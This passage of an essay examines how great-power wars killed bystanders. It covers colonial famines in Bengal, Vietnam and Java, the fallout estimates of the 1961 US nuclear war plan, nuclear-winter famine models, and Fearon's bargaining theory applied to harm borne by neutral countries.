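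Recruitment also provoked revolts in which people died. The Barué of Portuguese East Africa rebelled in 1917 against new taxes and growing demands for labour, and Lunn's civilian estimates include deaths in such rebellions. Influenza killed at least 2 million Africans in 1918 and 1919. Erlichman's entire civilian total is far smaller, so it must exclude most of these deaths. The disease spread along the army's supply lines and reached people weakened by hunger, but it would have come to Africa even without a campaign there.

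### Whether the African campaigns changed the outcome

Lord Kitchener, the British war minister, opposed an offensive in East Africa because he thought it would waste men and the peace conference would decide who got the territory anyway. Samson concludes that he was right. Lunn agrees that the fate of Germany's African colonies depended on the fighting in Europe, and that Germany would probably have lost them at Versailles even if nobody had fought in Africa.

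The campaigns may have affected how the winners divided the colonies. Belgium hurried to capture the town of Tabora in 1916 to gain something to bargain with, and Britain and France shared out other German colonies roughly according to their part in the war. The German commander, Paul von Lettow-Vorbeck, aimed instead to draw Allied troops and ships away from Europe. He diverted some shipping, but Samson finds that the campaign had no major effect on the war's result. If so, the carriers' deaths did almost nothing to preserve or upset the balance of power, the larger issue in the war.

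### Bengal, 1943

Hunger killed even more colonial subjects in the next war. The World Peace Foundation's *Hidden Victims of the Extended World War 1914-1945* cites the historian Cormac Ó Gráda's finding that hunger killed as many people as direct violence in each world war. Three of the worst famines struck Asian colonies.

The British viceroy declared India at war in September 1939 without consulting its elected politicians. Japan conquered Burma in early 1942, ending rice imports from there and exposing Bengal to invasion. To deny supplies to a Japanese army, the authorities removed rice from coastal districts and confiscated or destroyed tens of thousands of boats that villagers used to fish and take food to market. Military spending drove up prices, other provinces restricted grain exports, and the government prioritized feeding Calcutta's war workers. A cyclone and a crop disease damaged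 the rice harvest at the end of 1942.

An official inquiry put the deaths at 1.5 million, and most later estimates are between 2 and 3 million. Many victims died of malaria and other diseases in 1944, after the worst of the hunger had passed.

The economist Amartya Sen argued that Bengal did not have an exceptional shortage of food. By Sen's figures, the supply in 1943 was about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years but higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime inflation had made rice too expensive for farm labourers and fishermen. Critics answer that the crop statistics were unreliable and that the harvest had fallen much further than they showed. Ó Gráda accepts that there was a serious shortage but blames the authorities for putting the war effort ahead of relief.

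The war is central to Sen's account because it caused the inflation. If the critics are right, the cyclone and crop disease are more to blame, but the government still had to decide whether to bring in food. The War Cabinet in London repeatedly refused or cut India's requests for grain shipments because it wanted the ships for other purposes. Historians disagree about how many ships it could have spared. Even a modest number would probably have saved many lives by adding to the supply and persuading hoarders to sell. The harm was collateral, but officials knew about the famine long before they organised adequate relief.

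### Northern Vietnam and Java, 1944–1945

Japan moved troops into French Indochina in 1940 but left the French colonial government in place until March 1945. The Japanese and French authorities made farmers in northern Vietnam sell rice to the state at low prices, even after poor harvests, and pushed some of them to grow jute, cotton and oil crops instead. The north normally relied on rice from the south, but little got through because American aircraft bombed the railways and attacked coastal shipping to weaken Japan. Storms and floods ruined much of the autumn crop in 1944, and a cold winter followed.

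Estimates of the Vietnamese famine's death toll range from about 400,000 to 2 million. The higher figure comes from Ho Chi Minh's declaration of independence in September 1945, which blamed France and Japan. Many historians now prefer a figure around one million. Some put most of the responsibility on Japanese and French requisitioning, and others stress the weather and the collapse of transport. These causes are hard to separate, because requisitioning had emptied the stores that would have helped people through a bad harvest, and the bombing then kept replacement food from arriving. The Vietnamese had no say in joining either side, and both sides contributed to the famine.

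On Java, which Japan took from the Dutch in 1942, the occupation was more clearly to blame for starvation. The Japanese required farmers to deliver rice at low fixed prices and restricted trade between districts, so a district with a surplus could not easily sell to one that was starving. They also took trucks and ships for the war. They conscripted millions of labourers, known as *romusha*, and sent a few hundred thousand overseas, where many died. A drought in 1944 further reduced the already shrinking harvest.

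A common estimate of deaths from the famine on Java is 2.4 million. A later United Nations report gave 4 million for all of Indonesia, including forced labourers. Such totals can include births that never took place. The main dispute is about why food production fell. Drought explains part of the decline, but farmers also had little reason to grow rice that the state would take for almost nothing, and some hid what they had. Allied attacks on shipping made imports harder, but most of the measures that kept food from hungry districts were Japanese policies.

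### No vote, no seat and poor records

None of these people had voted for the war that killed them. Persia had a parliament, but the occupiers ignored its government's neutrality. Most of the others lived under a foreign governor or, in Denmark, an absolute monarch.

Few neutrals or colonial subjects had a say in the peace settlements. Persia sent a delegation to the Paris peace conference in 1919, but the great powers refused to hear it. India signed the Treaty of Versailles, but the British government had chosen its delegates. The victors transferred Germany's African colonies to new rulers without asking the inhabitants. In 1945 the Allies agreed at Potsdam that Chinese troops would occupy northern Vietnam and British troops the south, without consulting the Vietnamese. Denmark did somewhat better because its king attended the Congress of Vienna, but it had already lost Norway.

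Governments also kept poor records of these deaths. In Bengal, village watchmen reported deaths to the authorities, and the system broke down when watchmen died or left. In 2021, before Hay and Burke's recount, the War Graves Commission could say only that 100,000 to 300,000 East Africans who had died in British service were still not commemorated by name. *Imperial wars and the violence of hunger* (2023) also finds that the Persian famine had little place in Iran's national history or public commemoration, except between 2008 and 2013. Even a careful census would have missed some losses. Lunn tells of a Senegalese woman who miscarried when French recruiters took her brother from their village by force, and no French official recorded the miscarriage.

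## Nuclear deterrence and the people outside it

The great powers have not fought a general war since 1945. That is a serious objection to treating general war as the normal way to restore a balance of power. If nuclear weapons have made such wars too destructive to start, the Thirty Years' War and the world wars belong to a period that has ended.

### How deterrence could replace war

Of the five imaginary powers, A has a strength of 30 and D has 15, so D would lose a war against A without allies. Suppose D builds 40 nuclear missiles and hides some of them in submarines. A launches a surprise attack that destroys 36, and D fires the other four at A's largest cities. A can still conquer D, but doing so is probably not worth losing four cities. If A knows this in advance, it has good reason not to attack. Strategists use the term "second-strike capability" for D's ability to retaliate even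 after A's worst possible attack. Two powers that both have this capability deter each other.

This is still a balance of power, because neither side can dictate to the other, but it depends on how much damage each can do rather than on its share of total strength. A could double its army without making an attack on D more attractive. D also doesn't need a coalition, whose members might leave the fighting to one another. Coalitions stopped Napoleon and Hitler by defeating them, but a nuclear threat has failed if anyone has to carry it out.

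The United States and the Soviet Union reached this position during the 1960s. In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that a pre-emptive attack would severely damage only 42 percent of Soviet strategic forces, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011). Burr (2023), who edits declassified nuclear documents at the National Security Archive, describes a similar calculation from 1962. The Air Force wanted a force that could win by striking first. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told President Kennedy that in 1968 such a strike would still leave 100 Soviet missiles, which could kill roughly 50 million Americans. Kennedy let McNamara turn the proposal down.

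Deterrence could fail in several ways. The United States threatened nuclear war to deter a conventional invasion of Western Europe as well as a nuclear attack. Ellsberg (2009), who advised the Pentagon on nuclear planning, argues in *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* that this effectively let the Soviets set off a nuclear war, since a move against West Berlin could lead to an American first strike. Each side also feared that the other would strike first. Burr (2007) notes in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* that American plans included a pre-emptive option and that Soviet generals believed they needed one too, so a false warning could have started the war.

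Even a false alarm that officials recognized as false could be dangerous. In September 1961 the White House adviser Carl Kaysen pointed out that bombers recalled after six hours in the air would need eight hours on the ground before they could take off again. He feared that this temporary weakness would make officials reluctant to accept that an alarm was false (Kaysen 1961, *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*). Ellsberg had also learned that President Eisenhower had let field commanders launch nuclear weapons in a crisis if they lost contact with Washington. Communications between Washington and Hawaii failed about once a day.

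### Eighty-one years of peace, or of luck

Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, argued in *Only the Dead* (2019) that the long peace since 1945 is too short to prove that anything has changed. Braumoeller found an average of two very large wars per century over five centuries, or about a 2 percent chance of one starting in any year. If that rate still holds, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years is 0.98 to the 81st power, or about 19 percent. The chance falls to 5 percent, a common threshold in statistics, only after about 150 years. Braumoeller told Popular Science in *Is War Really In Decline?* that such wars would have to stay absent for another 70 to 75 years to show a change.

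The computer scientist Aaron Clauset reached a similar conclusion from the record of wars between states since 1823. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) compares this record with a model by Lewis Fry Richardson, in which wars begin at random but at a constant average rate, and their sizes follow a fixed pattern. The model fits so well that it would take nearly 100 more years to distinguish the long peace from a run of good luck. Clauset nevertheless calls himself an optimist in Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, because of evidence beyond the war statistics.

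Neither result shows that the risk has stayed the same. If deterrence has cut it from 2 percent a year to 0.5 percent, the chance of 81 years without a general war would be 67 percent, compared with 19 percent at the old rate. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 77 percent. That is moderate evidence that the risk has fallen, but even at the lower rate, the chance of a general war in the next hundred years would be 39 percent.

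The statistics also can't show that nuclear weapons caused the present peace. The great powers avoided a general war for 99 years after Waterloo without them, 18 years longer than the present peace has lasted. Clauset suggests that something that reduces war in the short run may promote it later. Nuclear weapons could also have made general war rarer but much deadlier, in which case the number of peaceful years is a poor measure of the danger.

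### The American war plan of 1961

American officials still judged nuclear war partly by how it would affect the balance of power. Burr describes a secret 1958 study of a war that would kill 50 million Americans and, within 30 days, 196 million people in the Soviet bloc and China. The study concluded that the "balance of strength" would favour the United States afterwards.

In the spring of 1961, Ellsberg drafted a question that the White House sent to the Joint Chiefs in Kennedy's name, asking how many people their plan for general war would kill in the Soviet Union and China. They replied with a graph that began at 275 million deaths within hours and rose to 325 million after six months. When Ellsberg asked about the rest of the world, the Chiefs added about 100 million deaths in Eastern Europe and perhaps 100 million from fallout in Western Europe, depending on the wind. They expected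 fallout to kill at least another 100 million people in mostly neutral countries near the Soviet bloc and China, including Finland, Austria, Afghanistan and India. The total was about 600 million, not counting deaths from Soviet retaliation.

Fallout is worst when a bomb explodes at ground level, because the blast throws up soil that becomes radioactive and comes down with the wind. Ellsberg writes that explosions at the submarine pens in Leningrad would have wiped out Finland. The blog post *Threat to neutral and allied states from an American nuclear strike* (2018) quotes a later account in which Ellsberg points out that no American warhead would have landed in the neutral countries and puts their deaths at up to 100 million.

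Researchers have not found the document behind the 600 million, though Burr says it may still turn up among unprocessed Pentagon records. The released estimates from June 1961 are 108 million deaths in the Soviet Union, 104 million in China and 2.6 million in Poland. The Soviet and Chinese figures add up to 212 million, well below Ellsberg's 325 million. Part of the gap may reflect timing, since Kaysen noted that the official casualty estimates covered only the first 72 hours. But Ellsberg's figure for the first hours alone was 275 million, so the estimates must also have differed in some other way.

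The released papers give no death toll for neutral countries, but they confirm that planners knew about the danger. A briefing for Kennedy, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), mentions limits meant to protect allies and people in the Soviet satellite states, who were presumably "not responsible for the acts of their governments". Burr reports that a declassified history shows radiation exceeding these limits, but the Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) maintains that the plan stayed within them because many weapons would explode in the air. That calculation assumed one weapon per target and ignored fallout from Soviet bombs.

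The next plan clearly broke the limits. Planners reduced the power of some weapons and raised the height at which they would explode, but under some conditions they still could not keep fallout on friendly, neutral and satellite areas within the limits. The Joint Chiefs approved the plan in June 1962 anyway and asked for further work on the problem. It was in force during the Cuban missile crisis that October. The documents support Ellsberg's claim that the war would have endangered neutral populations, but the figure of 100 million depends on his own account.

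China might have been a bystander too. According to the National Security Archive, the commandant of the Marine Corps complained that the plan did not distinguish between communist countries at war with the United States and those that were not. Ellsberg says the plan targeted Chinese cities even if China had no part in the crisis. The harm to Finland would have been collateral, because the plan would have worked just as well if every Finn had survived. The harm to people in targeted cities is much harder to call collateral, because the threat to kill them was part of what made the plan a deterrent.

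Kaysen thought a far less destructive plan might be possible. About 55 bombers would attack Soviet air and missile bases, with every weapon exploding in the air. The first raid would probably kill between 500,000 and a million people. A week later, the Joint Chiefs told Kennedy that attacking only military targets had "little practical meaning as a humanitarian measure" because of fallout and the targets' closeness to cities. Later presidents asked for smaller options and less harm to civilians. Nearly all American casualty estimates from the 1980s onwards remain secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much the plans improved.

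### From burning cities to failed harvests

Official estimates usually left out fire, which Ellsberg thinks would at least have doubled the deaths. In the 1980s scientists began to warn that smoke from burning cities might cause a "nuclear winter", which could kill people far beyond the reach of blast and fallout.

Nuclear explosions would start fires across a city. Where there was enough to burn, the fires could merge into a firestorm, and its heat would carry smoke high into the air. Rain soon washes out smoke that stays low. But soot is black, so sunlight warms it and the air around it, and both rise into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash the soot out. Winds would spread the soot around the world, where it could block sunlight for years. The ground would cool and less water would evaporate, so less rain would fall. Crops would grow more slowly, and many would die of cold or fail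 to ripen before the season ended. Countries with food to sell might then stop exporting it.

Recent forest fires support part of this account. Fires in Canada in 2017 and in Australia in 2019 and 2020 sent smoke into the stratosphere, where it rose higher as sunlight heated it and remained for months. But the largest of these fires produced only about 20,000 tonnes of soot, and the smallest nuclear war in the main famine study would produce 250 times as much.

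A team of ten climate, crop and fishery scientists published that study in *Nature Food* in 2022. They modelled how soot would change temperature, rainfall and sunlight, then used the results to estimate harvests of maize, rice, wheat and soybeans. They also modelled ocean fishing and the growth of grass for livestock. With 5 million tonnes of soot, crop calories fell by an average of 7 percent over the first five years, which would be the largest drop since records began in 1961. With 150 million tonnes, cropland cooled by up to 14.8°C. By comparison, the world was about 5°C cooler during the last ice age than it is now. Crop calories in that scenario fell by around 90 percent in the third and fourth years.

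| War | Weapons | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
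| India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| United States and allies–Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

The scientists assumed that people would eat all stored food in the first year, that international food trade would stop, and that half the grain normally fed to animals would go to people. Each country would then give 1,911 calories a day to as many people as it could support, and the famine column includes everyone else. Adding the two columns of deaths would count some people twice, because the famine figures are based on the whole pre-war population, including those the bombs would have killed.

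The assumption about trade matters most in the smaller wars. Ending trade would leave about 5 percent of the world without enough food even if harvests were normal. With 5 million tonnes of soot, countries could still feed everyone by sharing food equally. They could also do so with 47 million tonnes if people wasted no food and ate all the grain now fed to animals. Famine after an India–Pakistan war would therefore depend partly on what governments outside the war did. After the largest war, sharing could not save most people, because the world's food supply would fall by more than 70 percent.

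### How many of the hungry would be bystanders

The worst famine could occur outside the countries that fought. In the study's largest India–Pakistan war scenario, the food supply falls by 18 percent in India and 16 percent in Pakistan, but by 79 percent in the United States, 82 percent in China and 89 percent in Russia, because northern harvests are the most vulnerable to cold. These figures exclude the bombs' destruction of farms, roads and ports, which would make conditions in India and Pakistan much worse. But about 1.4 billion people lived in those two countries in 2010, the year of the study's population data. Even if all of them starved, 1.1 billion of the 2.5 billion people without food would live elsewhere.

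The same reasoning gives a minimum for the American–Russian war. The scenario has attacks on the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Germany, Britain and France, which together had about 2.1 billion people. Even if all of them were among the 5.3 billion without food, the other 3.2 billion would be 70 percent of the 4.6 billion people in the rest of the world. Other NATO members, such as Canada and Poland, would probably be at war too, but counting them all as belligerents lowers the share only to about two-thirds.

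No earlier general war came close to killing most of the world's bystanders. Most people survived even the Thirty Years' War and the famine in occupied Greece, and those far from armies and blockades were usually safer. Soot from a nuclear war would reach countries that no army had entered, and neutrality would not protect them. Australia and New Zealand might do better than most, because Australian wheat holds up well in the model, though they would probably receive many refugees.

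In most countries, fewer than a quarter of the people would be alive two years after the largest nuclear war. Bull's argument that states may sacrifice peace to preserve the state system is hard to apply to such a war, because little of that system might be left.

### Doubts about the soot

All these famine estimates depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, which is the product of several uncertain numbers:

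soot = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of fuel that burns × soot per kilogram burned × share that reaches the stratosphere

*Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a review of the research, concludes that the cooling would be abrupt and worldwide, but acknowledges work that disputes how severe it would be. Scientists at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated an India–Pakistan war and found that most of the soot stayed too low to have a lasting effect on the climate. Supporters of the higher estimates replied that the simulated fire was in a suburban area with much less fuel than a dense city centre.

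The food estimates have errors in both directions. The 2022 study left out hardier crops, greenhouses and emergency foods such as seaweed, all of which could save lives. It also left out radioactive contamination, damage from ultraviolet light and shortages of fuel and fertilizer, which would increase deaths.

Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to review the evidence. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the resulting report, examines four scenarios, from a single explosion to large exchanges, and finds major uncertainties and data gaps at every stage between the explosions and their effects on society. It recommends that government agencies support projects to compare the competing models. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the Academies also wanted researchers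 to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. The report did not assess fallout, the main danger to neutral countries in Ellsberg's account.

This uncertainty casts more doubt on a worldwide famine after a small war than after a large one. If three of the five numbers in the formula were half as large as the modellers think, there would be an eighth as much soot. The smallest India–Pakistan war would then produce about 0.6 million tonnes, which might barely affect harvests outside the region. The American–Russian war would still produce 19 million tonnes, slightly more than the war in the second row of the table, after which 926 million people run out of food. That number is more than ten times the highest usual estimate of deaths in the Second World War.

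## Why the warring powers leave bystanders out of the reckoning

American planners in 1961 knew that fallout from their own bombs could kill people in neutral countries, and they kept the plan. Governments can plan this way without hating anyone. Under a standard theory of war, two governments can consider everything they expect to lose and still ignore those deaths.

### The bargaining range

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) argues that because fighting destroys things both sides value, both would have been better off agreeing to the result beforehand, whatever it was. An explanation of war between rational governments therefore has to show why they could not reach such an agreement or could not rely on it.

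Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, such as a province that they could divide. A would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and the war would do 10 worth of damage to each side. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 70. These splits make up the bargaining range, and its width, 20, equals the total damage to the two sides.

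More generally, if the prize is worth 1 and A wins with probability *p*, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, where *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' costs. Fearon assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling with their states and that they can divide the prize. He thinks the second assumption is reasonable because states can usually add money or concessions on other issues to even out a deal.

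Now suppose the war would also do 300 worth of harm to bystanders. Fighting is still worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so the range is still 50 to 70. The war would destroy 320 to settle a dispute over 100, and people with no part in the bargaining would bear 94 percent of the loss. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and their standard example is a factory whose smoke ruins the neighbours' laundry.

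This does not prove that governments ignore bystanders. In Fearon's model, *c*<sub>A</sub> is the value that A itself places on the costs of war, so if A's ministers would give up 5 to spare the bystanders, that 5 belongs in *c*<sub>A</sub>. Outsiders' losses count only to the extent that a decision-maker cares about them.

Fearon also sets aside a similar problem inside each state, though he considers it very important in practice. Leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. If the leaders of A and B each feel only 2 of their country's 10 in losses, the range of settlements both prefer to war shrinks to between 58 and 62.

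### Why a deal can fail

In this example, there is always a deal that both sides prefer to war, so ignoring the bystanders does not cause a war by itself. Ignoring them matters when something else gets in the way of a deal.

One obstacle is that each side knows things the other doesn't and has a reason to lie about them. In July 1914 the German foreign secretary expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Russia's warnings had little effect because Russia would have given them even if it were bluffing. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even. Japan had better information about both armies but could not share it without endangering its war plans. The two countries then fought on land mainly in Manchuria, part of neutral China.

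In the example, suppose A does not know B's costs but thinks there is a 40 percent chance that they are 10 and a 60 percent chance that they are 30. B would accept a demand of 70 in either case, but would accept a demand of 90 only if its costs are 30. The larger demand is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 to A on average, so A demands 90. A gains 4 on average, while the bystanders, who face a 40 percent chance of losing 300, lose 120 on average. If A had to bear a tenth of their loss, war would be worth only 20 to A, the larger demand would be worth 62, and A would demand 70.

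The other obstacle is a commitment problem, in which a settlement fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it after growing stronger. Suppose both sides know that A's chance of winning will soon rise from 0.6 to 0.9. War would then be worth 80 to A, so B could expect at most 20 from a later settlement, and possibly nothing. Fighting now is worth 30 to B, so B fights. A would promise B 35 forever to prevent this, because keeping 65 is better than the 50 it expects from war, but no one can hold A to that promise.

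If B had to bear a tenth of the bystanders' loss, fighting now would be worth 0 to B. B would wait, because even the worst later settlement would leave it with at least 0.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that bargaining breaks down in this way whenever power shifts by more than the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, the shift is worth 30 and peace saves 20. If A would offer B the best terms B could expect later, the two powers would need to bear only slightly more than 10 of the 300 in harm to bystanders for peace to hold. A larger shift in power would require them to bear a larger share.

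Powell shows that the same condition explains wars over territory that makes its owner stronger. The reasoning behind a balancing coalition is similar. Once the strongest of the five imaginary powers has taken D, B and C have little reason to trust any promise about how it will use the extra strength. Powell's main historical case is Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could not "see any way of accommodating him".

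The First World War fits less well. German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans, and Russia could not credibly promise restraint. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war but probably did not cause the war by itself.

A rising power can sometimes avoid war by giving up part of its new strength or letting its rivals gain as much, which is how Fearon interprets the old practice of compensation. But great powers can ignore outsiders when they make peace as well as when they fight. When Prussia, Austria and Russia divided Poland, they took the compensation from the Poles.

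### What wars cost the countries that stay out

The bystanders' loss of 300 is an invented number. Economists have measured part of the real cost, mainly in lost trade and output. Monteiro (2025), in *Discussion of "The Price of War"*, calls the cost of war crucial to models like Fearon's and notes that most of what we know about it comes from the Second World War or from Britain and the United States.

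Glick and Taylor (2010), in *Collateral Damage*, used data on trade between pairs of countries going back to 1870. Their gravity model predicts how much two countries would normally trade from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. They estimated how far wars pushed trade below that level, for neutrals as well as belligerents, during the fighting and afterwards. They found large and persistent effects on trade and national income.

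Gowa and Hicks (2015), in *Commerce and Conflict*, are less pessimistic about the First World War. Countries that lost their usual trading partners found substitutes, and the cost of adjusting was small compared with the war's other costs. Some neutrals presumably gained customers this way, so wars do not harm every outsider's trade.

*The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent study and the broadest. It identifies 694 cases between 1870 and 2023 in which a war began on a country's soil, and follows the economies of 60 countries. It separates the places where the fighting happened from countries that fought elsewhere and countries that stayed out. The table gives its estimates for a war of about average intensity, with military casualties equal to 2 percent of the local population.

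| Country | Change in output compared with its earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Country where the fighting takes place | Falls by nearly 10% after about four years; full recovery takes about 12 |
| Country that fights only on foreign soil | No clear change on average |
| Neutral whose imports from the war zone had equalled 3% of its GDP | Falls by about 2% |
| Neutral with no such trade and no shared border | Little or no change |

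Imports worth 3 percent of GDP are a lot to buy from one country; Germany's imports from France were about 2 percent in 2023. Prices also rise in neutral countries that import this much from the war zone, probably because it produces less and has less to export. Share prices fall in countries that border the war zone, even if they trade little with it. In any given year, a country has a 20 percent chance of bordering a war zone and a 6 percent chance of being one.

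The second and third rows support the idea that the powers choosing a war may not suffer all the losses it causes. A country's output may not fall when it sends its army abroad, while a neutral that used to buy from the war zone gets poorer. But output is a poor measure of welfare in wartime, because it includes shells and uniforms. Federle and colleagues think military spending probably hides the losses of countries fighting abroad.

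Small percentage losses can also add up across countries. Suppose a war zone has an economy of 100 and sells goods worth 30 to five neutral countries, each with an economy of 200. Each neutral imports 6, or 3 percent of its GDP, so each loses about 4 in the worst year. Together they lose about 20, twice the war zone's own loss of 10. That is still far below the ratio of fifteen to one in the bargaining example. Reaching that ratio would take hunger and disease on the scale of wartime Persia, which output figures capture badly.

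These estimates have changed considerably. The June 2024 draft of *The Price of War*, by Federle, Meier and colleagues, put the fall in output in the war zone at about 30 percent, and a September draft by Federle and colleagues put it at 20 percent. Both drafts linked the harm abroad to distance, and the June draft found that very distant countries could even gain. The published version links it to trade and shared borders instead. It seems safe to conclude that close trading partners lose, but the size of the loss is much less certain.

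Wars might follow economic trouble as well as cause it. Federle and colleagues found that slow growth helps predict civil and colonial wars but not wars between states. Their results barely changed when they kept only wars between states and dropped six that seemed to have short-term economic motives. This makes it more likely that the wars caused the losses, though governments may also choose wars because of growth they expect, which is hard to measure.

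### When outsiders' losses do count

Warring powers have the most direct reason to consider outsiders' losses when a neutral might join the other side. In May 1915 a German submarine sank the British liner *Lusitania*, killing nearly 1,200 people, 128 of them Americans. Under American pressure, Germany restricted attacks on passenger ships later that year, and in May 1916 it promised not to sink merchant ships without warning. The risk of war with the United States was a strong restraint until January 1917, when German leaders decided that unrestricted submarine warfare could defeat Britain before an American army arrived. They resumed it in February, and the United States declared war in April. Norway was also neutral and lost about half its merchant fleet and some 2,000 sailors, but it was too weak for Germany to fear.

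A belligerent may spare a neutral country it needs for trade, much as an army living off the land needed to keep some peasants alive. An early version of Germany's plan for attacking France sent troops through the southern Netherlands. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1906, dropped that part because he wanted Germany to be able to import goods through a neutral country during a long war. Germany's need for trade spared the Dutch from invasion but did not protect the Belgians, whose country the army marched through.

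Gowa and Hicks conclude that trade deters war less when belligerents can find other trading partners. Trade pressure can also backfire. The United States cut off Japan's oil in 1941 after Japan moved into southern Indochina. Some historians argue that this convinced Japanese leaders they had to seize oil in Southeast Asia quickly, before Japan grew weaker. If so, the embargo penalized Japan for expanding but also created a commitment problem like B's.

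A powerful outsider may also fight to protect its own supplies. Fearon argues that the United States went to war over Kuwait to stop Iraq from controlling enough oil to dictate terms to buyers. The potential harm to the United States mattered greatly in the end, since Iraq had to leave Kuwait, but it had not deterred Iraq from invading.

Law had a weaker effect in 1914. The great powers had guaranteed Belgian neutrality by treaty in 1839, but Germany invaded anyway, and its chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, admitted to parliament that the invasion broke international law. The treaty helped a divided British cabinet agree to fight Germany, though many ministers also feared a German victory over France. The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war as a tool of policy, failed to prevent the Second World War.

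Public opinion influenced how Germany presented the war more than whether it fought. Fearon describes how Bethmann Hollweg hid the extent of German support for Austria in July 1914, because if Germany looked like the aggressor, he could lose the support of the Social Democrats at home and the British public could turn against Germany. Bethmann Hollweg also pretended to go along with British proposals for mediation. As a result, Britain may not have realised until 29 July that it needed to give a stronger warning, so fear of public opinion may have made the war slightly more likely.

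Sympathy is the hardest of these to separate from self-interest. During the First World War, an American-led commission under Herbert Hoover fed more than nine million people in occupied Belgium and northern France. Britain let the food through its blockade, and Germany agreed not to seize it. Many donors simply wanted to help hungry people, but both governments also wanted American goodwill. Sympathy strongly affected who ate but did almost nothing to shorten or prolong the war. American pressure also helped get relief into occupied Greece in 1942, but Bengal had no comparable outside backer in 1943.

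## Whether the result justified the deaths

Governments that ignored most bystanders may still have been right to fight. To show that they were, a defender of the wars for the balance of power has to establish four things:

- Domination by one power would have been worse than the war.
- Only war could have prevented it.
- The deaths were not out of proportion to the evil that the war prevented.
- The blame for the deaths lies with the power that sought dominance.

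Unlike the others, the claim about blame concerns who should be held responsible for the deaths. It could not show that a pointless war was worth fighting.

### If Germany had won

Nazi Germany is the clearest case in which domination would have been worse than war. During the war, SS planners worked on Generalplan Ost (General Plan East), a scheme for settling Germans in eastern Europe. According to Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial and research centre, the area had about 45 million inhabitants and included the Baltic states, Belorussia and parts of Russia and Ukraine. The planners wanted to expel some 31 million people to western Siberia as "racially undesirable" and to kill all of the five to six million Jews. Germany would enslave, "Germanize" or kill the remaining eight or nine million, and ten million Germans would then move in.

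These figures do not show how many of the people sent to Siberia would have died. If a third had, the plan would have killed 15 or 16 million people, including the Jews. Germany might never have found enough trains or ten million willing settlers. But the plan was more than a fantasy, because Germany had already murdered most of the Jews it could reach, expelled more than 100,000 Poles from the Zamość region and let about three million Soviet prisoners of war die.

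German domination would very probably have been worse than the Second World War, even though the war killed 70 to 85 million people, more than lived in the whole area of the plan. That total includes the victims of the Holocaust, the Soviet civilians whom Germany starved and shot, and the millions who died in Japan's invasion of China, and surrender would not have saved most of them. Nobody can measure the relevant number, which is the deaths that resistance added minus those it prevented. The plan covered only part of Europe, and a Germany without rivals could have gone on killing for decades.

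This is a stronger justification for the result than for the decision to go to war. Britain and France declared war in September 1939, before the SS had drafted the plan. They knew that Germany persecuted Jews and had seized Prague, but not that it would try to remove much of eastern Europe's population.

### If Napoleon had won

Napoleon's rule is much harder to judge. He ended serfdom in the Polish state he set up, though the nobles kept the land. The French freed the Jews of Rome from the ghetto and brought equality before the law to much of western Germany and Italy, at least for men. Some of the victors then reversed such changes. The pope sent Rome's Jews back to the ghetto, and Ferdinand VII of Spain revived the Inquisition, which Napoleon had abolished.

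Napoleon also restored slavery in French colonies in 1802, censored newspapers, and took money and soldiers from the countries he controlled. About half the army that invaded Russia came from outside France. But he had no plan to remove whole populations, and he needed living subjects to tax and conscript.

A defender of the coalitions can reply that a French victory would not have brought peace. Napoleon's one peace with Britain lasted only 14 months. Even a small rise in the death rate under French rule could have matched the toll of the wars. In a Europe of about 190 million people, one extra death per 1,000 people a year adds up to 5.7 million over thirty years, which is within the range of estimates for the Napoleonic Wars. Conscription and further campaigns under French rule might have raised the death rate that much, or not at all. The evidence is too weak to show that a French victory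 would have been worse than the wars that prevented it.

It also matters who would have suffered. Richard Cobden, a Manchester merchant who became a leading campaigner for free trade, argued in 1836 that most Poles were better off under Russia than they had been under their own nobles. He quoted a history reporting that Poland had scarcely a hundred looms for coarse woollen cloth in 1815 and six thousand by 1830. He blamed the Polish revolt of 1830 entirely on the nobility, who missed their old privileges. Cobden was trying to prevent a war with Russia, so he had a reason to describe its rule kindly, and the number of looms is weak evidence of what peasants wanted. But foreign rule could take away a nobleman's power while changing little for the people who worked his land.

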